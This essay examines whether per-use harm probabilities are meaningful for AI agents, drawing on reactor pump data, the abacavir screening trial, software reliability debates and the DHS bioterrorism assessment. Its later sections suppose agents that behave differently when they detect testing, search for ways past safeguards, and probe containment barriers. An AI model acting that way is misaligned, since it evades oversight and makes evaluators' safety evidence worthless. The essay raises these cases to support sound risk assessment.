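# Whether a per-use harm probability is meaningful for goal-directed AI systems

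## What a per-use harm probability means for a pump and for a drug

A per-use harm probability is the chance that one use of a system causes a stated harm. A use may be a dose of a medicine, a query to a computer program, or a demand on a pump (an occasion when it has to start). Engineers and doctors have used these figures for decades. A regulator can compare one with a limit, a designer can combine the figures for many parts into a figure for a whole plant, and a patient can weigh the risk of a drug against the illness it treats.

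AI agents are programs built on AI models that pursue a task through many steps with little supervision. Some people think there is no good way to say how likely one run of an agent is to end in serious harm, because a catastrophe caused by an agent would be more like a decision than a breakdown. Judging that view requires some understanding of what a per-use harm probability means in fields where hardly anyone objects to it. Its meaning is easy to explain for a reactor pump, but harder than it looks for an HIV drug.

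### Failures per demand and failures per hour

Nuclear plants keep pumps on standby to supply cooling water in an emergency. These pumps are idle most of the time, so the main worry is that one won't start when needed. *Enhanced Component Performance Study* (Idaho National Laboratory, 2023) tracked 1,309 standby motor-driven pumps and 649 that normally run at US plants, with data through 2022. Its reference figure for a standby pump failing to start is 5.88 × 10⁻⁴ per demand, or about one failed start in 1,700. Once a pump has started and run for an hour, the figure is given per hour of running instead. It is 8.12 × 10⁻⁶, or one failure in about 123,000 hours. Both figures come from *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events*, in which Idaho National Laboratory pools the records of US commercial plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses them in the risk models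 it works with day to day.

Each unit has its own formula. Take failures per demand, and write p for the chance that one demand fails. The pump starts on a given demand with chance 1 − p, and on n demands in a row with chance (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one failure in n uses is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With the laboratory's p, the chance of at least one failed start is 5.7% over a hundred demands and about 44% over a thousand. Multiplying p by the number of demands, n, gives nearly the same answer when the result is small, but at a thousand demands it gives 59%, which is much too high.

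For failures per hour, write λ for the rate and cut the running time into very short slices. The pump survives a slice of length dt with chance 1 − λdt. Multiplying the slices together, and letting them shrink, gives the chance of running for a time t without failure:

exp(−λt).

Pumps that normally run have a failure rate λ of 2.26 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so λt is about 0.02, and a pump has a 98% chance of running for a year without failing and an 82% chance of running for ten.

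Under this second formula, a pump's chance of getting through the next hour is the same after five years as after five minutes. Real pumps fit this formula only roughly. In its first hour of running, a standby pump fails at a rate of 9.13 × 10⁻⁵, about eleven times the later rate, so the laboratory keeps a separate figure for that hour. The probability that a pump fails in an eight-hour emergency, including failure to start, failure in the first hour and failure in the next seven, is about 7.4 × 10⁻⁴, or one in 1,360.

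The figure just worked out omits testing and maintenance, which take the equipment line around such a pump out of service about 0.66% of the time, nine times that figure. The same records therefore give very different answers for how often the pump breaks and how often it is unavailable when the plant needs it. This is why the definition of a per-use harm probability refers to a *stated* harm.

### When nothing has gone wrong yet

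Between 2003 and 2022 real, unplanned events called on standby pumps to start 1,698 times, and every one of them started. A rate of zero is the wrong conclusion. The better question is how high the true rate could be without making a clean record surprising. Set the chance of n successes in a row at 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so taking logarithms gives p ≈ 2.996/n. After n uses with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule, for n above 30, to fellow surgeons reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. They credited it to a 1983 paper by the statistician James Hanley.

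For the pumps, the bound is 3/1,698, or about 0.0018, which is three times the laboratory's own figure. Two decades of emergency starts without a failure are not enough on their own to show that the pumps are as reliable as engineers believe. That would take about 5,100 starts without a failure. Supporting a claim of one harm in a million uses would take three million uses without harm.

The 95% means that if the true rate were at or above the bound, a record this clean would occur at most one time in twenty. This is different from a 95% probability that the rate lies below the bound, which would require a prior, a probability distribution over the possible rates set before the data come in. With no failures in the data, the result depends heavily on the prior. After 1,000 clean uses, a prior that treats all rates as equally likely gives an average estimate of about 0.001. The Jeffreys prior,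 another standard choice for people who want to assume little, gives half that. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* criticizes supposedly neutral priors on these grounds and recommends a prior based on what people already know.

The same paper warns against using the upper bound as a cautious stand-in for the estimate. Suppose a new operation has harmed none of its first 30 patients, so its upper bound is 10%, and the old operation harms 5% of patients. A surgeon who compares those two numbers will keep using the old operation, even if everything else known about the new one suggests it is safer.

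### What the formulas assume

All of this arithmetic depends on four conditions:

1. There is a repeatable trial, with a clear rule for what counts as one use and what counts as a failure.
2. The chance p is stable over the uses that go into the count.
3. The uses are independent, so that one failure does not make another more or less likely.
4. Future circumstances resemble the past ones that supplied the data.

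Pumps meet these conditions tolerably well. The trial is repeatable, though people have to decide what counts as a failure. Laboratory staff read the failure reports and exclude starts that were slow but still fast enough, as well as faults caused by maintenance while it was under way. Until 2015 they also gave partial weight to pumps in poor condition that would probably have failed within a day. Now they count only outright failures.

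As for stability, the rate moves. In an earlier edition of the pump study, Ma and Mack (2019), in *Enhanced Component Performance Study*, listed 7.96 × 10⁻⁴ failed starts per demand, from data for 1998 to 2015. The current figure, from data for 2006 to 2020, is about a quarter lower. The laboratory moved the window to keep the estimate close to present-day performance while leaving enough data to estimate from, and that compromise faces anyone who estimates a rate that drifts. The rate also differs between pumps. Those in standby service-water systems make up 35% of the standby pumps, but they produced 47% of the failed starts between 2013 and 2022. (Part of that may come from more frequent starts.)

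Independence is the condition most likely to cause trouble. Plants install two or more pumps so that the plant stays safe if one fails. If two pumps fail independently, the chance that neither starts is p², about one in 2.9 million. But the laboratory finds that design faults and human error in maintenance and procedures are among the leading causes of failure, and a crew that misadjusts one pump may well misadjust the other. If one failure in twenty came from a cause that disables both pumps, the chance of losing both would be one in 34,000, about 85 times higher. Nuclear engineers keep a separate database of such common-cause failures.

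The remaining assumption is that the future will resemble the past. Most of the data come from tests, but the estimates are meant for emergencies. Idaho National Laboratory treats this as a standing concern and checks the estimates against real demands. At the estimated rates, the 1,698 real demands should have produced about 1.0 failed starts, and they produced none. The 34,231 hours of emergency running beyond the first hour should have produced 0.3 failures, and they produced one. Both results are consistent with the estimates. The check is weak, though, because even if pumps failed to start twice as often in emergencies as estimated, there would still have been about a 14% chance of seeing no failed starts. Where engineers doubt that tests resemble emergencies, they drop the test data. For relief valves, the laboratory now counts only real demands. It also gives separate figures for events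 that ordinary tests may not capture, such as a pump having to restart during an emergency.

### Abacavir

Before genetic screening, doctors diagnosed a hypersensitivity reaction in about 5 to 8% of patients during their first six weeks on abacavir, an antiviral drug for HIV. The symptoms were fever, rash and gut or breathing trouble, and they got worse with each dose. Patients recover quickly after stopping the drug, but restarting it can be life-threatening. In 2002 two research groups independently linked the reaction to HLA-B\*57:01, an inherited variant of an immune-system gene.

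*HLA-B\*5701 Screening for Hypersensitivity to Abacavir* (Mallal, Phillips and colleagues, 2008) reports PREDICT-1, a trial that tested whether screening for the variant would prevent the reaction. GlaxoSmithKline, the drug's maker, paid for it. The researchers randomly assigned 1,956 adults in 19 countries, all of whom needed abacavir and had never taken it, to two groups. In the screened group, a laboratory tested for the variant first, and carriers did not get the drug. In the unscreened group, patients started the drug without screening, and the laboratory tested their stored blood only at the end. Neither the patients on abacavir nor their doctors knew which group the patients were in. The doctors watched for reactions for six weeks. Because fever and rash have many causes, patients with a suspected reaction later had a skin patch test, which identifies the true immune reaction.

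| Patients who took abacavir | Reaction suspected by doctor | Reaction confirmed by patch test |
|---|---|---|
| Unscreened group, all | 66 of 847 (7.8%) | 23 of 842 (2.7%) |
| Unscreened group, carriers | 30 of 49 (61.2%) | 23 of 48 (47.9%) |
| Unscreened group, non-carriers | 36 of 798 (4.5%) | 0 of 794 |
| Screened group (non-carriers) | 27 of 803 (3.4%) | 0 of 802 |

Screening worked, and it also showed that the 2.7% rate in the unscreened group, though a valid average, described neither carriers nor non-carriers. About half of the carriers in that group reacted, and none of the non-carriers did. Across both groups, none of the 1,596 non-carriers had a confirmed reaction, so by the rule of three their risk is below 0.19%.

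The 48% for carriers may also be an average. Nineteen of the 49 carriers in the unscreened group took the drug for six weeks with no sign of a reaction, and Mallal and colleagues conclude that the variant is necessary for the reaction but not sufficient. Some other fact about carriers might divide them into groups with higher and lower probabilities. The average across all patients also depends on how many of them carry the variant. In PREDICT-1, where 84% of the patients on abacavir were white, 5.6% of those enrolled carried it. In a population where 1% carry it and carriers react as often, about 0.5% of patients would have a confirmed reaction to the same drug at the same dose.

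### Which rate is the rate?

A reference class is the set of cases used to calculate a frequency. A patient about to take a first dose belongs to many reference classes, such as people with HIV, people of a certain ancestry, and carriers of a genetic variant. Each class has its own rate of harm, and the rates alone don't determine which one is the patient's real risk. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

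The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that other informative accounts of probability run into versions of this problem, not just those that define probability as frequency. Part of his answer was to treat conditional probability as the basic notion. On this view, a reaction has one probability given that the patient carries the variant and another given only that the patient has HIV, and we should stop looking for a probability with no "given" in it. Hájek conceded that this does not tell us which condition to use when making a decision.

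*Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) argues that the reference class problem remains even if we treat the probability as a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability, which can attach to a single event. One still has to say which objective facts should constrain the credence. This seems right, because a doctor who has a credence of 2.7% that a patient will react to a drug, but has left the patient's positive gene test unread on the desk, has made a mistake, whatever one thinks probabilities are. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues more hopefully that statistical methods can reduce the problem when one predicts for a great many individuals at once, though they cannot settle it for any one of them.

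Yet the population rate was useful before anyone knew about the gene, and it would still be useful in a clinic that couldn't test for it. A clinic treating a thousand patients like those in PREDICT-1 should expect about 27 true reactions. It can use that figure to train its staff, warn its patients and compare abacavir with other drugs, provided that the mix of patients stays roughly the same and that measurement doesn't change who reacts. People rarely state the second condition because testing clearly doesn't change patients' genes.

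The rate of suspected reactions, unlike the rate of confirmed ones, depended on what doctors knew. In the screened group, where no one could be a carrier and no reaction was confirmed, doctors still suspected a reaction in 3.4% of patients. Similarly, in earlier blinded trials, doctors reported the reaction in 2 to 7% of patients who were not taking abacavir. *First large, multicenter, open-label study utilizing HLA-B\*5701 screening for abacavir hypersensitivity* (2008) describes an unblinded North American study in which doctors knew their patients had tested negative and suspected a reaction in fewer than 1%. The two populations differed, so this knowledge may not explain the whole gap, but earlier unblinded studies had also found fewer false diagnoses among patients known to be negative. Knowing a test result can change a doctor's diagnosis but not a patient's immune reaction.

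### Chance and ignorance

Aleatory uncertainty is treated as chance variation from one trial to the next, like the roll of a die. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing a fact that is the same in every trial. The formula for n uses is suited to aleatory uncertainty, but it can give badly wrong results when the uncertainty is about a fixed fact, as the example of abacavir shows.

The 2.7% is a valid average over patients, but it can't be converted into a constant risk per day of treatment, because a patient's genes are the same every day. Half of the confirmed reactions in PREDICT-1 had begun by day eight, and none began after day 21. Each day without a reaction is evidence that the patient is not someone who reacts, so the daily risk falls towards zero. Spreading the 2.7% evenly over the six weeks of the trial gives about 0.066% a day, and compounding that over a year gives a 21% chance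 of a reaction, which is wrong because it assumes the daily risk never falls.

How to label an uncertainty is partly up to whoever builds the model. Before 2002 a statistician would have treated the abacavir reaction as chance, and afterwards as ignorance of a gene. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a review of the machine-learning literature on the subject, cites the engineers Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen for the view that the labels only record which uncertainties a modeller means to reduce. It also shows how far the usual definitions diverge, using the example of an observer who knows that an event happens either every time or never. The observer's epistemic uncertainty is as large as it can be if the term means disagreement between the remaining possibilities, but close to zero if it means the number of possibilities left. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic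 Uncertainty* (Bickford-Smith, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) goes further and argues that the common usage is incoherent, because two words have to cover too many different quantities. The words are adequate here as long as one says each time which fact is unknown and whether it stays fixed from use to use.

The fixed fact is often a disposition, meaning what a system would do in each set of circumstances, whether or not those circumstances ever arise. Of the 55 carriers in the screened group, 54 never took abacavir in the trial, and the other took it by mistake and stopped promptly. Screening reduced the carriers' exposure to the drug without changing their disposition to react to it.

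### The objection for systems that pursue something

A goal-directed system varies its actions with its circumstances in ways that tend to bring about some outcome. It need not be conscious. A thermostat is goal-directed to a small degree, and an AI agent is more so because it can try another approach when the first is blocked. The agent's circumstances are everything about a use that affects what it does: the task, the information it has, its opportunities, and any signs that someone is watching or testing it.

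The objection to a per-use figure for such a system is roughly that a pump breaks by accident, while an agent that breaks into another company's server does so because of what it is pursuing and what it finds in its way. It will do so in those circumstances and not in others. Saying that the agent does serious harm in one run out of 100,000 is then like saying that an accountant embezzles on one working day in 10,000. The rate may be correct, but an employer can't use it to work out what the accountant would do when deep in debt and alone with the books.

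This form of the objection would also rule out the probabilities we use for pumps and drugs. Pump failures have definite causes too. The laboratory sorts them by cause, such as worn parts, faulty design or a missed step in a procedure, and its list has an entry for unidentified causes but none for pure chance. Engineers even assign failure probabilities to software that makes the same mistake every time it gets the same input. Large differences in risk between cases don't make an average meaningless either, since abacavir harms roughly half of carriers and no non-carriers, and doctors prescribed it for years using the average risk. The same is true of harm that depends on choice, since insurers price burglary, which people choose to commit.

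An AI agent may be different because its conduct can respond to tests, safeguards and opportunities. A carrier's immune system does not react differently because a trial is under way. When PREDICT-1 kept carriers off the drug, confirmed reactions stopped, and no other patients began to react in their place. An agent that can recognise a test may act one way in the test and another way in real work, in which case ten thousand test runs without harm give a rule-of-three bound only on its conduct in tests. An agent that meets a safeguard may look for a way around it, so the harm rate measured without the safeguard is a poor guide to the rate with it. The opportunity that leads to harm may be one that never came up in testing. Copies of the same agent also share one disposition, unlike burglars. If one copy would take a certain opportunity, the others probably would too, so a thousand runs that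 meet that opportunity are closer to one trial than to a thousand.

An agent could do those things, but experiments are needed to show how far a given system does them, and the answer may differ between systems. An agent that acted the same way whether or not anyone was testing it, and whatever safeguards surrounded it, would be much like abacavir, except that its risk would vary with the kind of situation rather than the kind of patient. As with the drug, evaluators could look for the circumstances that carry the risk and estimate a conditional harm probability, the chance of harm given those circumstances, instead of one average over all uses. That search is harder when an agent changes its behavior in response to being measured, because the measurement is then one of the circumstances that can affect the risk.

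## Reactor software that fails the same way every time

Nuclear plants have begun to use computer programs to shut down reactors in an emergency. Unlike a pump, a program doesn't wear out. Any mistake in it was there on the first day, and the program will fail whenever the conditions that trigger the mistake occur. Its failures are more like an AI agent's than a pump's are, because they come from a fixed disposition meeting particular circumstances. But the program is barely goal-directed, so it is a good test of whether a fixed disposition is enough to make a failure probability meaningless.

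### Every time or never

*Deterministic v Stochastic Behaviour of Software* (Ladkin, Thimbleby and Thomas, 2024) describes an argument that computer scientists sometimes encounter. A program that starts in the same state and receives the same inputs goes through the same steps and gives the same output, so on any one input it fails either every time or never. Because nothing about this is random, the argument goes, statistics designed for coin tosses and worn bearings don't apply. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reports that standards disagree on the issue, with IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, accepting statistical estimates of software failure and DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, rejecting them.

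Ladkin and colleagues answer that the argument confuses being determined with being predictable. A thrown die obeys the laws of motion, so someone who filmed its release could in principle compute which face will land on top. People who can't record the throw are still right to give each face a one-in-six chance. Rushby gives the engineers' reply in *What Is Software Assurance?*, where he writes that a bug is certain to cause a failure whenever similar circumstances recur, but that those circumstances occur by chance.

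Littlewood (1996) points out in *Evaluation of Software Dependability* that nobody knows which inputs will make the program fail or which inputs it will receive. The first uncertainty is epistemic, since the faulty inputs are the same on every run. Engineers treat the second as aleatory.

### Where the probability comes from

The distribution of inputs or situations that a system meets in real use is its operational profile. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, define a program's probability of failure on demand as the chance that it gives a wrong output on an input drawn at random from that profile. Write Q(d) for the share of demands that are of kind d, and let F(d) be 1 if the program fails on d and 0 if it doesn't. Then

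probability of failure on demand = Σ Q(d) × F(d).

In other words, it is the share of the operational profile that falls in the faulty region. Suppose two plants run identical copies of a shutdown program whose only fault is that it does nothing if coolant leaks while a pressure sensor is out of service. The shares below are invented.

| Kind of demand | Program's response | Share at plant A | Share at plant B |
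|---|---|---|---|
| Turbine stops | Correct every time | 70% | 60% |
| Feedwater stops | Correct every time | 29.9% | 38% |
| Leak, all sensors working | Correct every time | 0.09% | 1.9% |
| Leak, one sensor out of service | Fails every time | 0.01% | 0.1% |

The same program fails on one demand in 10,000 at plant A and one in 1,000 at plant B. For this reason, Littlewood warns against speaking of "the" reliability of a program. The choice of reference class matters here as it did for abacavir. For leaks alone, the failure rate is higher at plant A, at 10% compared with 5% at plant B.

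In *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure*, Ladkin illustrates this with an urn that holds one ball for each past run. Each ball is labeled with the run's input and colored black if the program failed or white if it succeeded. The balls never change color, but the color of a ball drawn at random is a matter of chance.

For the same reason, a second copy of the program is little use as a backup. *A Review of Software-Induced Failure Experience* (Chu, Martinez-Guridi and colleagues, 2006) calls the conditions that trigger a dormant fault an "error-forcing context" and states that a context that makes one copy fail makes every channel running the same software fail. If one copy fails once in 10,000 demands, two copies that receive the same input also fail together once in 10,000 demands.

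Programs written by separate teams do better, but not by as much as multiplying their failure rates implies. In a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, which Daniels and Tudor recount, such programs failed together substantially more often than expected. Littlewood attributes this to some inputs being hard for everyone. Suppose two programs each have a 10% chance of failing on each of the hardest 1% of demands and never fail on the rest, so each fails once in 1,000 demands overall. Even if they fail independently on each hard demand, both fail on 0.01 × 0.1², or one demand in 10,000, whereas multiplying their overall failure rates gives one in a million.

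### The Brookhaven workshop

This argument mattered to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission because it needed to know whether its risk models could include software as well as pumps. In 2008, on its advisory committee's recommendation, the commission asked Brookhaven National Laboratory to bring together specialists from around the world to look for a "philosophical basis" for including software failures. The workshop's report came out the following year, according to NRC's *Transmittal of Report on Workshop on Philosophical Basis for Incorporating Software Failures* (2009).

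Brookhaven staff summarised the outcome in a 2011 NRC draft, *Development of Quantitative Software Reliability Models for Digital Protection Systems*. The panel settled on a philosophical basis and agreed that software failure rates and probabilities can go into reliability models. It also identified a few general methods for estimating them. The draft describes software failure as occurring when an input interacts with the system's internal state and triggers a fault already present, which fits the engineers' reply.

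Although there was agreement that the number makes sense, the same draft reports no consensus on how to estimate it. It describes statistical testing as the preferred method, but warns that test inputs may not represent real use. One remedy is to take the inputs from accident scenarios in a plant's own risk model. An NRC advisory subcommittee later heard how Brookhaven was trying this on a control system at Idaho's Advanced Test Reactor. A review for ONR, the British nuclear regulator, covered 52 documents and included two workshops in 2022. It concluded that no single method is enough to estimate software reliability accurately.

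### When a run counts as a coin toss

The formulas for clean records assume, for programs as for pumps, that each run has the same chance of failure and doesn't depend on earlier ones. Such runs are Bernoulli trials, like tosses of a coin. Ladkin and Littlewood say that assessors must first show this and all of the following:

- The output depends only on the input, with nothing carried over from earlier runs.
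- Every run starts from the same defined state, or assessors spot and leave out every run that doesn't.
- Someone detects and records every failure, including any that another failure hides.
- Future inputs have the same distribution as the recorded ones.
- No unnoticed feature of the surroundings affects the result.

The paper uses "same distribution" to mean an identical distribution, and gives an example. Some critical software has a maintenance mode in which it stops doing its normal job. A particular combination of inputs switches this mode on. The supplier's records leave the mode out, which seems sensible. A new customer's inputs match the records except that they occasionally include that combination, and the program fails each time.

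This condition requires high precision. If the new profile moves a share δ of demands from one kind to another, the probability of failure can change by as much as δ. So unless one knows where the faults are, a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands is safe only if the profile is right to within about one demand in 10,000.

People can also be wrong about a program's surroundings. In another of their cases, a developer assured assessors that a program did not use satellite navigation signals. When the assessors switched on a jammer, the program soon stopped working properly.

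Daniels and Tudor focus on memory. Suppose a program adds one to a counter on every run. The counter's maximum is 65,535, and on the next run it returns to zero and causes a wrong output. After 65,535 correct runs, the rule of three puts the failure rate below one in 21,000, but the next run is certain to fail. For cases like this, Ladkin and Littlewood propose treating everything between one restart and the next as a single input. Counted that way, all those runs belong to one unfinished trial. The remedy suits reactor protection software, which often returns to its initial state after each demand.

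Another of Daniels and Tudor's examples is a program that mishandles 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without failing, then failed on 29 February 2020. Restarting it every night would have made no difference, because the record before the failure still wouldn't have included a 29 February.

Daniels and Tudor call the coin-toss model of software fundamentally flawed, but accept that it may suit a simple safety interlock with no memory. Ladkin and Littlewood defend the model for a similar kind of program. The two sides disagree more about how often real software meets the model's conditions than about the mathematics.

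### How far testing can go

Even when every condition holds, testing can support only modest claims. To show with 95% confidence that a program fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000, testers need to run 30,000 demands without a failure. For 99% confidence, they need 46,000. Rushby regards one in 10,000 as about the lowest failure rate that testing can show in practice.

The builders of Sizewell B, a British reactor, faced this difficulty. The original target for the software in its main protection system was a failure probability below one in 10,000. People doubted that anyone could demonstrate this, and a new analysis of the whole plant found that one in 1,000 would be enough. Littlewood calls this result "somewhat fortuitous", because by then it was too late to extend the simpler backup system without considerable delay.

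Other reliability targets are far beyond what testing can show. Regulators expect a digital protection system to be at least as reliable as the older equipment it replaces, which fails about once in 100,000 demands. According to the NRC draft, testing for this would take hundreds of thousands of demands. Flight-control software must fail less than once in a billion hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, and 95% confidence would take three times as long. Running many copies at once shortens the test, but Daniels and Tudor object that running a million copies for an hour each gives little evidence about whether one copy can run for two hours.

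In a 1993 paper that Daniels and Tudor quote, Littlewood and Strigini drew the general conclusion that even if engineers built software this reliable, they wouldn't know it until the software had been through a very great deal of real use. They also concluded that better statistics would not solve this problem.

### The chance that there is no fault at all

An assessor can instead estimate the probability that the program contains no fault that could cause the harm. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the Risk due to Software Faults*, call this the probability of perfection. In their experience, people who approve life-critical software already see an extra check as raising this probability rather than lowering a failure rate.

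Let c be the probability that the program has no such fault, and let p be its chance of failing per demand if it does have one. The chance that it gets through T demands without failing is

c + (1 − c)(1 − p)^T.

As T grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the first stays the same. The chance that the program ever fails is therefore at most 1 − c, however long people use it.

Evidence that software has no fault matters most for systems that are used a great many times. Bertolino and Strigini compare a reactor protection system, which might face 60 demands in 30 years, with a critical system in a model of car that makes three billion trips. The reactor system has a 94% chance of never failing even if it fails once in 1,000 demands on average. The car system has only a 5% chance of never failing even if it fails once in a billion trips. Being 90% sure that the car system has no fault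 is therefore far more reassuring than knowing that its failure rate is one in a billion.

Testing can then raise the probability that there is no fault. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a program has none, and thinks that if it does have one, it fails on one demand in 10,000. The program then handles 10,000 realistic demands correctly. A fault-free program would certainly do this, and a faulty one would do it with probability (1 − 0.0001)^10,000, or about 0.368. By Bayes' rule, the probability of no fault is now

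0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.368) ≈ 0.961.

The chance of any failure, over all future use, is at most about 3.9%.

A per-use figure would not show this. The program's chance of failing on the next demand is 0.039 × 0.0001, or about one in 250,000. Treating that as a constant, independent risk over a million demands gives a 98% chance of at least one failure, but the true figure is at most 3.9%. This is the same mistake as compounding the average risk of abacavir day by day.

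The 3.9% depends on the assumed size of the fault. If a faulty program failed only once in a million demands, 10,000 demands without a failure would raise the assessor's confidence that the program has no fault from 90% to only 90.1%. The original 10% ceiling holds for a fault of any size, since a clean record can't make a fault more likely. It also holds if the operational profile changes, because a program with no fault is correct on every possible demand.

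Justifying the 90% is hard. Bertolino and Strigini think such a claim is plausible for a program that does something very simple and has been thoroughly checked, or where a formal proof rules out a particular kind of failure. Otherwise an assessor would want to know how many similar programs had no faults, and hardly anyone collects those figures. They add that a program has to be judged against what users need, since it can match its written specification and still do harm. Daniels and Tudor give the example of the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which the software did what its requirements specified, but the requirements were unsafe.

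Littlewood nevertheless finds a claim of no faults easier to believe than a claimed rate of one failure in a billion hours. People can support a claim of no faults with a logical argument that a simple design contains no mistakes. If they claim the failure rate instead, they admit that there may be mistakes but ask others to believe that the effect is extremely small.

### From reactor software to AI agents

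AI models usually choose their outputs partly at random, but the engineers' reply still holds. A policy is a rule that sets how likely a system is to take each action in each situation. For a fixed policy, F(d) can be any probability between zero and one, and researchers can estimate it for a single query to a language model. The probability of harm is still an average over the operational profile, and it is calculated the same way whether or not the policy pursues a goal. If the profile is known, a goal-directed system therefore has a per-use harm probability in the same sense as a shutdown program.

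But an agent helps determine its own profile. When it meets a locked door and looks for another way in, it influences what it meets next, whereas a shutdown program has no influence over whether the next emergency is a leak. Treating a whole run as one use, as Ladkin and Littlewood do with a program's inputs between restarts, makes the average well defined again, though only for the safeguards in place at the time. Even then, the runs aren't independent if an agent leaves files or messages that later runs can read.

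Security engineers face a similar problem. Littlewood hoped to measure security by the rate of breaches, as reliability engineers measure failures, and acknowledged that important questions were still open. At plant A, a saboteur who knew about the fault could disable a sensor and cause a leak. The program's chance of failing would rise from one in 10,000 to near certainty, even though its code hadn't changed. An agent searching for a way past a safeguard could likewise raise the chance that the software meant to contain it will fail.

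Clean tests are also weaker evidence of safety if an agent behaves differently in the situations testers can produce than in real use. For the assessor who is 90% sure that there is no fault, the fault would now be a disposition to do harm in some real situations. If the agent would never act on that disposition in a test, all 10,000 tests will be clean whether or not it has the disposition, so the assessor should remain 90% sure. If it would act on the disposition at the normal rate in a tenth of the tests and never in the rest, 10,000 clean tests should raise the assessor's confidence to 90.9%, compared with 96.1% for the shutdown program. More tests of the same kind would help only in the second case.

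A claim that an agent has no harmful disposition at all would avoid both problems, since it doesn't depend on a profile. But a large AI model is complex, and no proof covers everything it might do. It is more plausible to claim that a simple barrier around the agent, such as a program that blocks every outside connection, has no gaps. Rushby makes a similar case for pairing a complex system with a backup simple enough to be free of faults. If there is a 1% chance that the barrier has any gap, the agent's chance of ever getting through is at most 1%, however often or cleverly it tries. That 1% has to cover the installed barrier, including its hardware and settings, because a proof about a program doesn't extend to the machine that runs it.

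## The dispute over attack probabilities in the 2006 US bioterrorism assessment

After the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) used reactor-safety methods to assess bioterrorism, risk analysts argued for years about how to assign probabilities to deliberate attacks. A saboteur who knew about a fault in reactor software, for example, could turn a one-in-10,000 failure into a near certainty. A 2004 presidential directive required regular assessments of the threat from biological weapons, with the first due by January 2006. *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (Ezell, Bennett and colleagues, 2010) reports that DHS considered three methods and chose one based on probabilistic risk assessment, which nuclear engineers had developed for accidents. According to slides that DHS later released (DHS, 2008), its contractor, Battelle, told reviewers that the move from power-plant accidents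 to terrorism was "in general straightforward".

### The event tree

The assessment covered 28 biological agents, such as the bacterium that causes anthrax. For each one, Battelle built an event tree, a diagram that branches wherever events could go more than one way. The National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk* lists its 17 stages in order of time. A group decides to attack, picks one of eight kinds of target, picks an agent, and then has to obtain, produce and transport it, while the authorities get several chances to step in. One route through the tree is a scenario. Its probability p is the product of the probabilities along its branches, and multiplying p by the expected number of deaths, C, gives its share of the risk. The risk from an agent is the sum over all its scenarios:

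risk = Σ p × C.

For anthrax alone the full tree had more than 35 million scenarios.

Terrorists decided the outcome at 12 of the 17 stages in the assessment's event tree, whereas a typical branch in a reactor's event tree is whether a pump starts. Each of the terrorists' options still had a probability, and these probabilities came largely from experts. For the choice of agent, specialists from the intelligence agencies made a rough ranking, based mainly on "familiarity", and Battelle scored the agents for lethality, stability and how easy they were to acquire. Battelle then multiplied the specialists' score, raised to the power 0.6, by its own, raised to the power 0.4. If the specialists scored one agent twice as high as another and Battelle did the reverse, the agent the specialists scored higher would be rated about 15% more likely to be chosen.

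The published results contained no absolute probabilities. DHS divided each biological agent's risk by the total, so the risks added up to one. The National Academies objected that if better detection and response cut the expected deaths from every agent by two-thirds, none of these figures would change. DHS replied that the White House had asked for a ranking. A ranking can help divide a budget among agents, but not decide how large the budget should be.

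### Decisions treated as chance

DHS had asked the National Research Council, an arm of the National Academies, to review the method. In its 2008 report, the council recommended that nobody base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected its deficiencies. The review committee had found mathematical mistakes and needless complexity, but its most basic objection was to how DHS treated terrorists' decisions. The committee wrote that the probability that an adversary takes some course "should be an output of analysis, not an input".

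The committee's point rests on the difference between an event tree, where chance settles every branch, and a decision tree, where at some branches a person picks whichever option leads to the best result. In the DHS tree, the probability of a choice could depend on earlier branches but not on what came after it. If scientists discovered that one agent was far deadlier than anyone had thought, the model's estimate of deaths would go up, but the probability that terrorists would choose that agent would stay where the experts had put it. Likewise, a new vaccine would lower the estimated deaths from attacks with one agent without raising the probability that terrorists would use another.

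The model also assumed that groups start attacks at a steady rate, as engineers assume for failures of a running pump. The committee thought this could hold only until the first detected attack. It expected every probability in the tree to change at that point, whether or not the attack succeeded, judging by what the United States did after 11 September 2001.

A related mistake concerned repeated attacks. If each further attack succeeds with probability q, and the series ends at the first failure, the expected number of successes after a successful first attack, counting that one, is

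1/(1 − q).

For q = 0.9 this is 10. The formula in the DHS report gave 1.25, and a later correction gave 91. DHS accepted the error but said it did not affect the relative risks. Even the correct formula assumes that a tenth attack is as likely to get through as a second.

Five committee members made a weaker argument in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). They argued that experts using the method before the 2001 attacks would have given small probabilities to the choice of the World Trade Center as a target and of aircraft as weapons, and that multiplying these would have made the risk look insignificant. But any scenario described in enough detail has a tiny probability, which is why the method adds up millions of them. The total will be too low if the experts' probabilities are too low or if they leave scenarios out, but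 not simply because probabilities are multiplied.

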